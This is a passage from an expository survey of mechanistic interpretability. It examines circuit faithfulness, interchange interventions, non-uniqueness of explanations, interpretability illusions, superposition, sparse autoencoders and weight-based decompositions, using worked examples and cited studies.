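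If ablating a component has little effect, that doesn't prove the component is irrelevant, because other components may compensate for its loss. A researcher who suspects this can hold the later heads at their normal values during the ablation, as path patching does, or remove the suspected backups at the same time.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit also disturbs the parts inside it, because they now receive unusual inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion, and they tested whether it makes researchers choose the wrong circuit. They compared circuits of equal size in pairs and gave each circuit S two scores. The first was faithfulness,

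F(S) = −(average of D(p_M ‖ p_S))

where p_M and p_S are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to possible answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. The second score, Q, was usually the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model. Faithfulness misranks a pair if it prefers the circuit with the lower Q.

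Four automated search methods found circuits for four tasks in trained language models. With resampling, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, since the Q of the circuit that scored higher was on average only one or two percentage points lower.

Other replacements could do much more harm. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping some components of published ones for components outside them. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one. On this task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the edited pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero replacement, slightly worse than chance. The average loss from a mistake under zero replacement was more than 25 points.

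To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, and this held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result shows that a suitable restoration usually exists, but not that a typical one works. They acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information the circuit couldn't compute on its own.

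Geng and colleagues' measure also has a weakness, because they measured Q under resampling. "Worse" therefore means worse at matching the model while receiving signals from other prompts, and context distortion can affect that score too. Part of the jump on Greater-Than may come from a difference between two kinds of replacement. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism. Their experiments therefore show that faithfulness is an unreliable guide to behaviour, but not how often relying on it leads to the wrong mechanism.

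### Necessary but not sufficient

A component that makes no difference to a phenomenon, whatever else a researcher changes, is not part of the mechanism for it. Causal role is part of what makes something a mechanism, not just evidence for one. But ablating a single component of a mechanism may have no visible effect, because other components may compensate. The backup heads are a borderline case because they contribute little to the choice of "Mary" in an ordinary run, but they belong to any mechanism for how GPT-2 small still outputs the name when other heads are ablated.

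Causal relevance is not enough to make a component a mechanism. The first MLP block strongly affects the choice of name, but nobody would call it the mechanism for that choice. An intervention can also produce its effect through a pathway that is normally dormant, as has happened in some experiments that patched only part of an activation. To show that they have found a mechanism, researchers have to explain what each part does and how the parts depend on one another, and run interventions whose results would have been different if that explanation were wrong. Patching the position and word signals provides this kind of evidence, whereas a faithfulness of 87% is compatible with many other explanations.

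## Whether interventions single out one mechanism

The patching experiment that separated position signals from word signals in GPT-2 small worked because the two accounts predicted different outputs. Causal abstraction turns that idea into a general test. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, states which activations in the network stand for each variable, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations. In practice, several algorithms can pass for the same network, so a pass alone doesn't identify which mechanism the network has. The number that can pass depends heavily on what counts as a match.

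### Swapping one variable between two inputs

An alignment map specifies which network states count as which states of the algorithm. An interchange intervention then uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The researcher runs the algorithm on s, records the value of one variable, and runs the algorithm on b with that variable set to the recorded value. In the network, the researcher patches the activations that the map assigns to that variable from s into b. If A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the swap and N(b, s) is the network's, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which they agree:

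IIA = (number of pairs with A(b, s) = N(b, s)) / n²

where n is the number of possible inputs. If there are too many pairs to try, researchers take a random sample.

Suppose a small network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. We count an output above 0.5 as 1 and anything lower as 0.

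| x, y | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One proposed algorithm computes P = "x or y" and Q = "x and y", then outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. The map assigns P to h₁ and Q to h₂. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping P in the algorithm changes P to 0 and leaves Q at 1, so the output is 0. In the network, the same swap changes h₁ to 0 and leaves h₂ at 1, so the output is −2, which also counts as 0. The algorithm and the network agree on all 16 pairs, which gives an IIA of 1. Swapping Q also gives an IIA of 1. The next table compares this algorithm with two rivals when h₁ is swapped.

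| Proposed algorithm | What h₁ stands for | Pairs that agree | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0 | P | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |
| Output 1 if P and Q differ | P | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| Copy x, then output 1 if the copy and y differ | The copy of x | 9 of 16 | 0.56 |

All three algorithms compute XOR correctly. Ordinary inputs can't distinguish the two that use P and Q, because no input makes P equal 0 while Q equals 1. The swap from (0, 0) into (1, 1) creates that combination, and the rule "P and Q differ" then wrongly predicts 1.

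### Many perfect explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, making it small enough to search almost exhaustively.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of neurons and connections as a separate network, and 85 of these subsets computed XOR perfectly. In each circuit, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with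 an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm. That count covers only minimal mappings, excluding any that a broader mapping already includes.

These numbers overstate how many rival mechanisms there are. Only the 159 mappings had to pass interchange interventions, while a gate interpretation just had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network, and several differ only in which gate they assign to the last neuron. Those gates give different outputs only for combinations of inputs that the neuron never receives in an ordinary run, so interchange interventions could rule some of them out, as one did in the example above.

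Some of the mappings are near duplicates too. In the second network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings. One was "x or y, and not both", and another was the logically equivalent "not (both or neither)", which used the same two neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. It seems better to count these two as one mechanism with two descriptions. But some real ambiguity remains, because the other two formulas also assigned a variable to a neuron in the second hidden layer, and "x or y" could be in either of two neurons.

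When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Among the networks with at least one explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. When they trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell until there were four gates, then did not change significantly. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each one.

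It is hard to know what this implies for language models, which are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks. XOR has only four inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its final layers, which they had made only three neurons wide so that they could search them. The experiment suggests that richer inputs don't remove the ambiguity, but it doesn't test a wide network. They accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears with scale should explain why.

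### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

In the XOR networks, each variable had its own neuron or group of neurons. Features in larger networks are often spread across many neurons, so Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search. The method re-expresses a layer's activations h in new coordinates φ(h), where φ is an invertible function. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs and converts the result back to activations with φ⁻¹. Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. In the original method, φ is essentially a rotation, so each new coordinate is a direction in the layer's activation space.

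The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
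- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, which are the swaps that researchers perform in practice. The proof constructs φ one layer at a time:

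1. Give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, and leave at least one coordinate unused.
2. Choose φ so that each coordinate, taken alone, has a different value for every activation vector the layer can produce. This is possible because there are only countably many such vectors but uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate then identifies everything the layer has computed, so it is enough to determine the value of any variable.
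3. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. If the combination never arises in an ordinary run, φ⁻¹ can convert it into any activations not already in use. Work out which output the algorithm requires, and choose activations that make the network produce it.

In step 3, the map φ carries out the algorithm, and the network only produces the answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing φ requires complete information about the network and its activations.

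The small XOR network above shows why the second condition matters. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so swapping any part of the hidden layer between them leaves the output at 1. The algorithm that copies x and compares the copy with y requires an output of 0 when x comes from (1, 0) and y from (0, 1). No alignment map for that layer can make this algorithm fit, because the layer does not distinguish the two inputs. Transformers are less likely to rule out an algorithm in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights keeps different inputs distinct with probability 1, if we ignore rounding error.

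### Perfect scores on untrained language models

A random network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Sutter and colleagues tested random networks experimentally instead. They used the indirect-object task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. They used an invertible neural network with up to eight layers for φ.

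With the most complex maps, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The test used new sentences but no new names. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task even with full training. IIA scores only the output after a swap, so a model that gets the original sentence wrong can still have a perfect score. Then the ability to choose the right name must come mostly from φ, which learned from a million swaps.

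As a model trains, the variable evidently becomes easier to isolate with a simple map. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at around step 3,000, eight-layer maps were nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the random starting point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. A researcher who used only the eight-layer maps would have missed this change.

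### The older argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers of mind had already argued over a similar result. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves by fixed rules between a limited number of states. Suppose an automaton with no inputs goes through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can label its states during minutes one and three "A" and its states during minutes two and four "B". The rock then also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle suggested that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to objects.

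David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation also has to get the counterfactuals right. The rock would have to move to the correct next state from any state it might have been in, but Putnam's labels cover only the states it was actually in. Chalmers recognised that this condition isn't enough, since any object with a reliable clock and a dial can still implement every automaton without inputs. A program's state usually has several components, so he also required each component to correspond to a separate part of the object, and the parts to interact as the program requires in every combination of their states. A rock is very unlikely to satisfy all these conditions for anything but a simple program.

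Putnam's labels and Sutter and colleagues' proof both depend on choosing the map after working out what it must produce. Their theorem is narrower because it covers only networks that solve the task and algorithms for that same task. It also meets Chalmers's first requirement, since interchange interventions already test counterfactuals. The proof fails his requirement of separate parts, because every coordinate in it depends on the whole layer. But applied strictly, that requirement would also exclude variables that a network really does spread across shared neurons.

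Chalmers's reply does not remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. Their mappings assign different variables to different neurons and pass the test when a researcher swaps one variable at a time. Chalmers would also want every combination tested. He gives a good reason to deny that a network implements every algorithm, but a network may still pass the test for several.

### Waking a dormant pathway

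Restricting φ to rotations has a problem of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a single direction can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far an activation vector extends along v, then patching v from a source into a base gives

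h_patched = h_base + (p_source − p_base)v

A network that copies its input x illustrates the problem. Its hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ is called dormant because it can affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Patching the diagonal direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although h₃ is still 1. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in h₁ to push h₂ to a value it never normally has.

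Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 small. An MLP layer lies between the heads that send the position signal and the name movers that receive it, but the original study found that this layer contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in the layer that seemed to carry the signal, and another in the residual stream at the same depth. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the patched model favours the wrong name on average.

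| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model, so the layer doesn't normally pass on the position signal. Patching along the learned direction has a large effect, but most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output is removed. A direction that carried the signal should keep most of its effect in this test, as the one in the residual stream did. MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because many directions in their activations don't affect their output. In GPT-2 small, these directions span at least 2,304 of a layer's 3,072 dimensions.

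Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argued that the explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model.

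The copying network gives some support to the point about definitions. Along the diagonal, the network stores x/√2 and multiplies it by √2, which gives x. The two directions at right angles to it contribute x and −x, which cancel. We could say that the diagonal carries the signal and that h₃ is half of a cancelling pair. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in this example, but answer that a similar relabelling in GPT-2 small would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate components. They also think it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel exactly.

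Their answer is persuasive if the aim is to find a mechanism, because the patch gives the MLP layer values outside its normal range, and the 2021 account of mechanisms excludes such interventions. Wu and colleagues are right that the direction works if the aim is only to control the model.

The illusion can be hard to detect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the change a patch makes along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two runs, so the patch need not look unusually large. If patching one direction has a stronger effect than patching everything, that is a warning sign but not proof, since the same was true of the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream.

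### What it costs to exclude the extra explanations

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' proof no longer applies under this restriction, which also fits their finding that linear maps work better as a model learns the task. They are inclined to take that finding as support for linear representations, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

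Restricting the maps to linear ones requires an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, but these cases aren't decisive because a linear map can isolate the few dimensions that contain either shape. Their example of recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly is stronger, since a researcher who uses only linear maps could wrongly conclude that such a network has no variable for the sequence. Linear maps don't guarantee a single answer either. The XOR mappings used only groups of neurons, and the dormant pathway needs only one direction.

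Another possibility is to allow any map but charge for complexity:

score = IIA − λC(φ)

where C measures how complex φ is and λ sets the charge. Researchers would have to agree on both. Researchers who use probes faced the same choice, and Sutter and colleagues say they never resolved it. One way to avoid choosing λ is to report the accuracy at every level of complexity and compare the trained model with a random one. For Pythia, that comparison shows a clear difference at one or two layers and none at eight. But it supports only the claim that training made a variable easier to isolate, and it counts against any network that uses a variable in a complicated form.

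Testing φ on new inputs is more promising, provided they are different enough from those used in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, complex maps were still perfect and linear ones did reasonably well. The earlier 100% on the random model had apparently depended on testing with names used to train φ.

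They also trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, equal or unequal. One proposed algorithm only stored the first vector. A map for this algorithm scored over 99% when they fitted it to only 1,000 examples and tested it on those same examples. On new examples, maps for it scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that generalises.

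Testing on new examples doesn't always expose a bad match. For another algorithm on the same task, complex maps scored over 80% on new examples even when the network was random. Researchers also have to decide which differences between inputs matter. New names worked well for Pythia because the task is about names. Testing on new examples can't rule out an explanation that works on every input. Méloux and colleagues had already tested all four inputs to XOR, and the illusory patch in the copying network works for every pair of numbers.

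Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. This would probably eliminate many of their circuits, but a complete account of a large model might be no simpler than the model.

The last option is to give up uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may likewise not care which of several successful explanations is right. But the engineer can't rely on the chosen explanation for untried interventions, because explanations that have matched so far may differ on new cases. A researcher who gives up uniqueness also can't call the result *the* mechanism.

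Accepting more than one explanation is harmless when they differ only in wording or level of detail, as the two equivalent XOR formulas do. But if two explanations predict different outputs for some intervention, at least one is wrong, and running that intervention would show which.

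## Whether the structure divides into parts with functions

To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher must first decide which parts of the network could represent the algorithm's variables. They could be neurons, attention heads or learned directions, and each choice divides the network differently. Philosophers and systems theorists were asking what makes one division of a system better than another long before researchers studied the internals of neural networks.

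### Strong ties within parts, weak ties between them

Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within their parts and weak between them. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and responds only to their overall state over a longer one.

Simon's example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose it has two rooms of two cubicles each. Heat crosses each partition at a rate k, and crosses the wall between each pair of facing cubicles at a much lower rate ε. Temperature differences within a room shrink at a rate of about 2k, while the difference between the two rooms' averages shrinks at a rate of 2ε. If k is a hundred times ε, temperatures even out about a hundred times faster within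 each room than between the rooms. One temperature per room is therefore enough to predict the slow change between rooms.

In their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson based an account of scientific discovery on two steps, decomposition and localisation. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part of the system. In the copying circuit, one attention head leaves a trace of the previous token at each position, and another matches the current token against those traces. A structure is functionally decomposable if both steps succeed and the parts affect one another mainly through the connections that the resulting explanation describes.

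A transformer processes its input in a single pass, so Simon's contrast between the short and long run doesn't carry over. Researchers can instead measure how far the effect of removing two parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

If A and B work independently, I is about zero. In the copying circuit, removing either head abolishes copying and removing both has no further effect, so I is far from zero, as we should expect within a mechanism. If the circuit is a nearly separate part of the network, its interactions with everything outside it should be much weaker. That boundary can be hard to draw. In the name circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, removing the name movers changes what several other heads contribute.

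### Why neurons and heads are doubtful parts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, concludes that networks don't naturally divide into the neurons, heads and layers that programmers build them from. Many neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread across several layers.

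The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2), (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, a later layer measures how far the activations extend along its direction and sets negative results to zero.

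| Features present | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

A feature is recovered perfectly when it occurs alone, but two features that occur together weaken each other, so the arrangement works well if features rarely coincide. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for very many almost perpendicular directions, so the interference can be much smaller than it is here.

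In this example, the first neuron's activation depends on all three features, so it has no single function. Each of the three directions has one function, and they interact only when features coincide. If the superposition hypothesis is right, networks may still be nearly decomposable, but researchers have to look for directions instead of neurons. Older methods such as principal component analysis can't find them, because these methods return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues caution that the hypothesis may be useful without being true.

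### Building curve detectors by hand

Sometimes neurons do seem to be the right parts. *Curve Detectors* describes how curve-detecting neurons change across four consecutive layers of InceptionV1. An early layer contains neurons for small concentric curves and for lines with a row of shorter lines sticking out of them. In the next layer, the curve neurons prefer one orientation but also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The ten well-studied neurons, one layer later, no longer respond to those opposite curves. They still respond to angles, but they respond more strongly as the experimenters round the corner into an arc.

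*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the handmade version of curve-detecting neurons that Kästner and Crook called a severe test. Each curve detector receives positive weights from detectors for lines and simpler curves that lie along its arc. The whole family shares this wiring in rotated form, so explaining one detector largely explains the others.

A rebuild like this is better evidence of functional parts than a set of labels. The label "line detector" describes when a neuron fires, and would be just as accurate if no later neuron used that neuron's output. Labels are also easy to produce, since even autoencoder entries from random language models could be described well. To rebuild the detector, the researchers had to specify what each part passes on, to which other parts, and with what sign. If they had left out an essential part or connected the parts wrongly,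 the result would probably not have responded to curves.

The rebuild also showed that the line-and-curve account leaves out what some of the trained weights do, because the handmade detectors handled colour and texture less well than the trained ones. A harder test would be to replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and check whether the network still classified images correctly. Matching responses to drawn curves can't establish that it would, because later layers may depend on how the neurons respond to fur or brickwork.

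Even here, neurons don't give a complete list of parts. The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the range of orientations, and researchers using sparse autoencoders found more curve detectors that fill some of those gaps.

### Autoencoder features split and absorb one another

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary entries, were meant to recover the directions that a network represents in superposition. But the entries depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrower ones. For example, separate entries for commas and full stops might replace a single entry for punctuation. In the extreme case, the dictionary would have one entry for every activation in its training data, and would reconstruct them all perfectly without identifying anything they have in common.

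Another problem is absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. They studied entries that appeared to detect words beginning with a certain letter. An entry for words beginning with S would fire on most such words but not on "short", because a separate entry for "short" represented that word's first letter instead.

The autoencoder's training objective rewards this. Suppose s and t are perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "begins with S" and t is the direction for the word "short". The activation is then s + t for "short" and s for other words beginning with S. Two dictionaries reconstruct all these activations exactly.

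| Dictionary entries | Amounts used for "short" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1.41λ |

Training selects the second dictionary because it has a lower penalty, even though the network in this example represents the two properties separately. Anyone who labelled that dictionary's first entry "begins with S" would be wrong about "short".

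In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that autoencoder entries are not canonical units, meaning that they do not form a unique and complete list of indivisible features. When they moved entries from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary directions, and it broke many entries into simpler ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An autoencoder can therefore divide the Einstein entry, but it would take an intervention to show whether the language model itself ever uses the three pieces separately.

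Replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them also worsens the model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this in GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million entries, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The entries an autoencoder learns depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lack good entries for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chat transcripts have them.

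Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for small wording changes that alter which entries are most active. Replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap between the top 20 entries before and after to 0.37 (1 means the same entries) for an autoencoder on GPT-2, averaged over layers. For a transcoder, a related tool that predicts an MLP's output from its input, the overlap fell only to 0.79. Some of the change may reflect a real change in GPT-2's processing, because its predicted next word also changed in 21% of these cases.

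### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders describe a computation's input and output activations, but the computation itself depends on the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the case for dividing the weights directly: if gradient descent encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for components that add up to the original weights, each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, which confined the method to toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix W into pieces of the simplest kind:

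W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pieces with importance 1 must stay, but removing any combination of pieces with importance 0, fully or partly, should hardly change the output. During training, an optimiser searches for the combinations that change the output most.

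This requirement discourages splitting one piece into several. Suppose the method made two copies of a piece and used the first for news articles and the second for fiction. On a news article, the second copy would count as unimportant, so turning it on or off should make no difference. But with both copies on, the piece's output doubles. The method therefore does better with a single piece for both kinds of text.

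The experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues supports this. They gave the method 38,912 pieces, and it used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 needed at each token. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a somewhat stricter count. By contrast, the number of transcoder entries in use rose roughly in step with the size of the dictionary.

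Many pieces also span several attention heads. One head in the model looks like a typical previous-token head, but other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces with weights in several heads, one that helps form queries and one that helps form keys. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the match scores eliminated this attention in every head where it had been substantial. An analyst who treated each head as a separate part would have described the same operation several times.

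The main drawback is that the pieces alone are less accurate than the original model. The table compares the original model's loss with the loss when only the pieces run, without a correction term for the weights they don't capture. The last column gives the point in training when the original model had the same loss as the pieces alone.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
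| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Deliberate attacks do more damage. After a search for the worst combination of pieces to remove had run for 20 steps, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every possible attack. That may be right, but some combinations of these pieces clearly can't be removed without changing the model's predictions. The stable count still matters because it means that the number of pieces available did not determine how many the method found. Other choices may have determined it, including the simple form of the pieces and the weight given to each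 term in the training objective, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that those choices are the best.

### Training networks that come apart

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. At the same accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

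One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has two steps:

1. In an early MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at either kind of opening quote. Another becomes positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, which lets it find the opening quote. It uses the second neuron's signal as the value and copies it to the end of the string, where it determines which quote the model predicts.

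The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. This count is a crude measure of how separate the circuit is, because it ignores how strong the other 32 connections are and how often they matter. By the same measure, a circuit for closing nested lists is much less separate. Its six channels have 283 connections, and further components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

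The researchers nevertheless understood the list circuit well enough to predict a failure. The circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, long nested lists made the model close one bracket instead of two. They caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which is some evidence that those models count brackets in a similar way.

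The improvement extends to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that the method will ever work on the most capable systems. In the more complicated circuits, concepts are still spread across several neurons. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, and they chose those three because they looked simple.

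The circuits are still emergent, because forcing weights to zero doesn't specify how to close a string. But the constraint is partly responsible for their neatness, and an ordinary network may do the same task in a more tangled way. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the quote signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other kind of quote. They call this result preliminary, and it is more direct evidence of control over the ordinary model's output than of a shared circuit.

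### One task name, several mechanisms

Researchers also have to decide how to divide up behaviour, and they usually do so by task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a single task has a single circuit. They first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. They scored each circuit for faithfulness, where 1 means that it matches the model and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Almost all of its connections belonged to one or both of the separate circuits, so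 two circuits were involved even though the faithfulness scores were high.

They then made variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. They compared 136 pairs across three models.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
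| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 93 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit failed on the other variant. In an extreme case, the circuit that Qwen2.5-7B uses for the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that item and 0.27 on the eighth.

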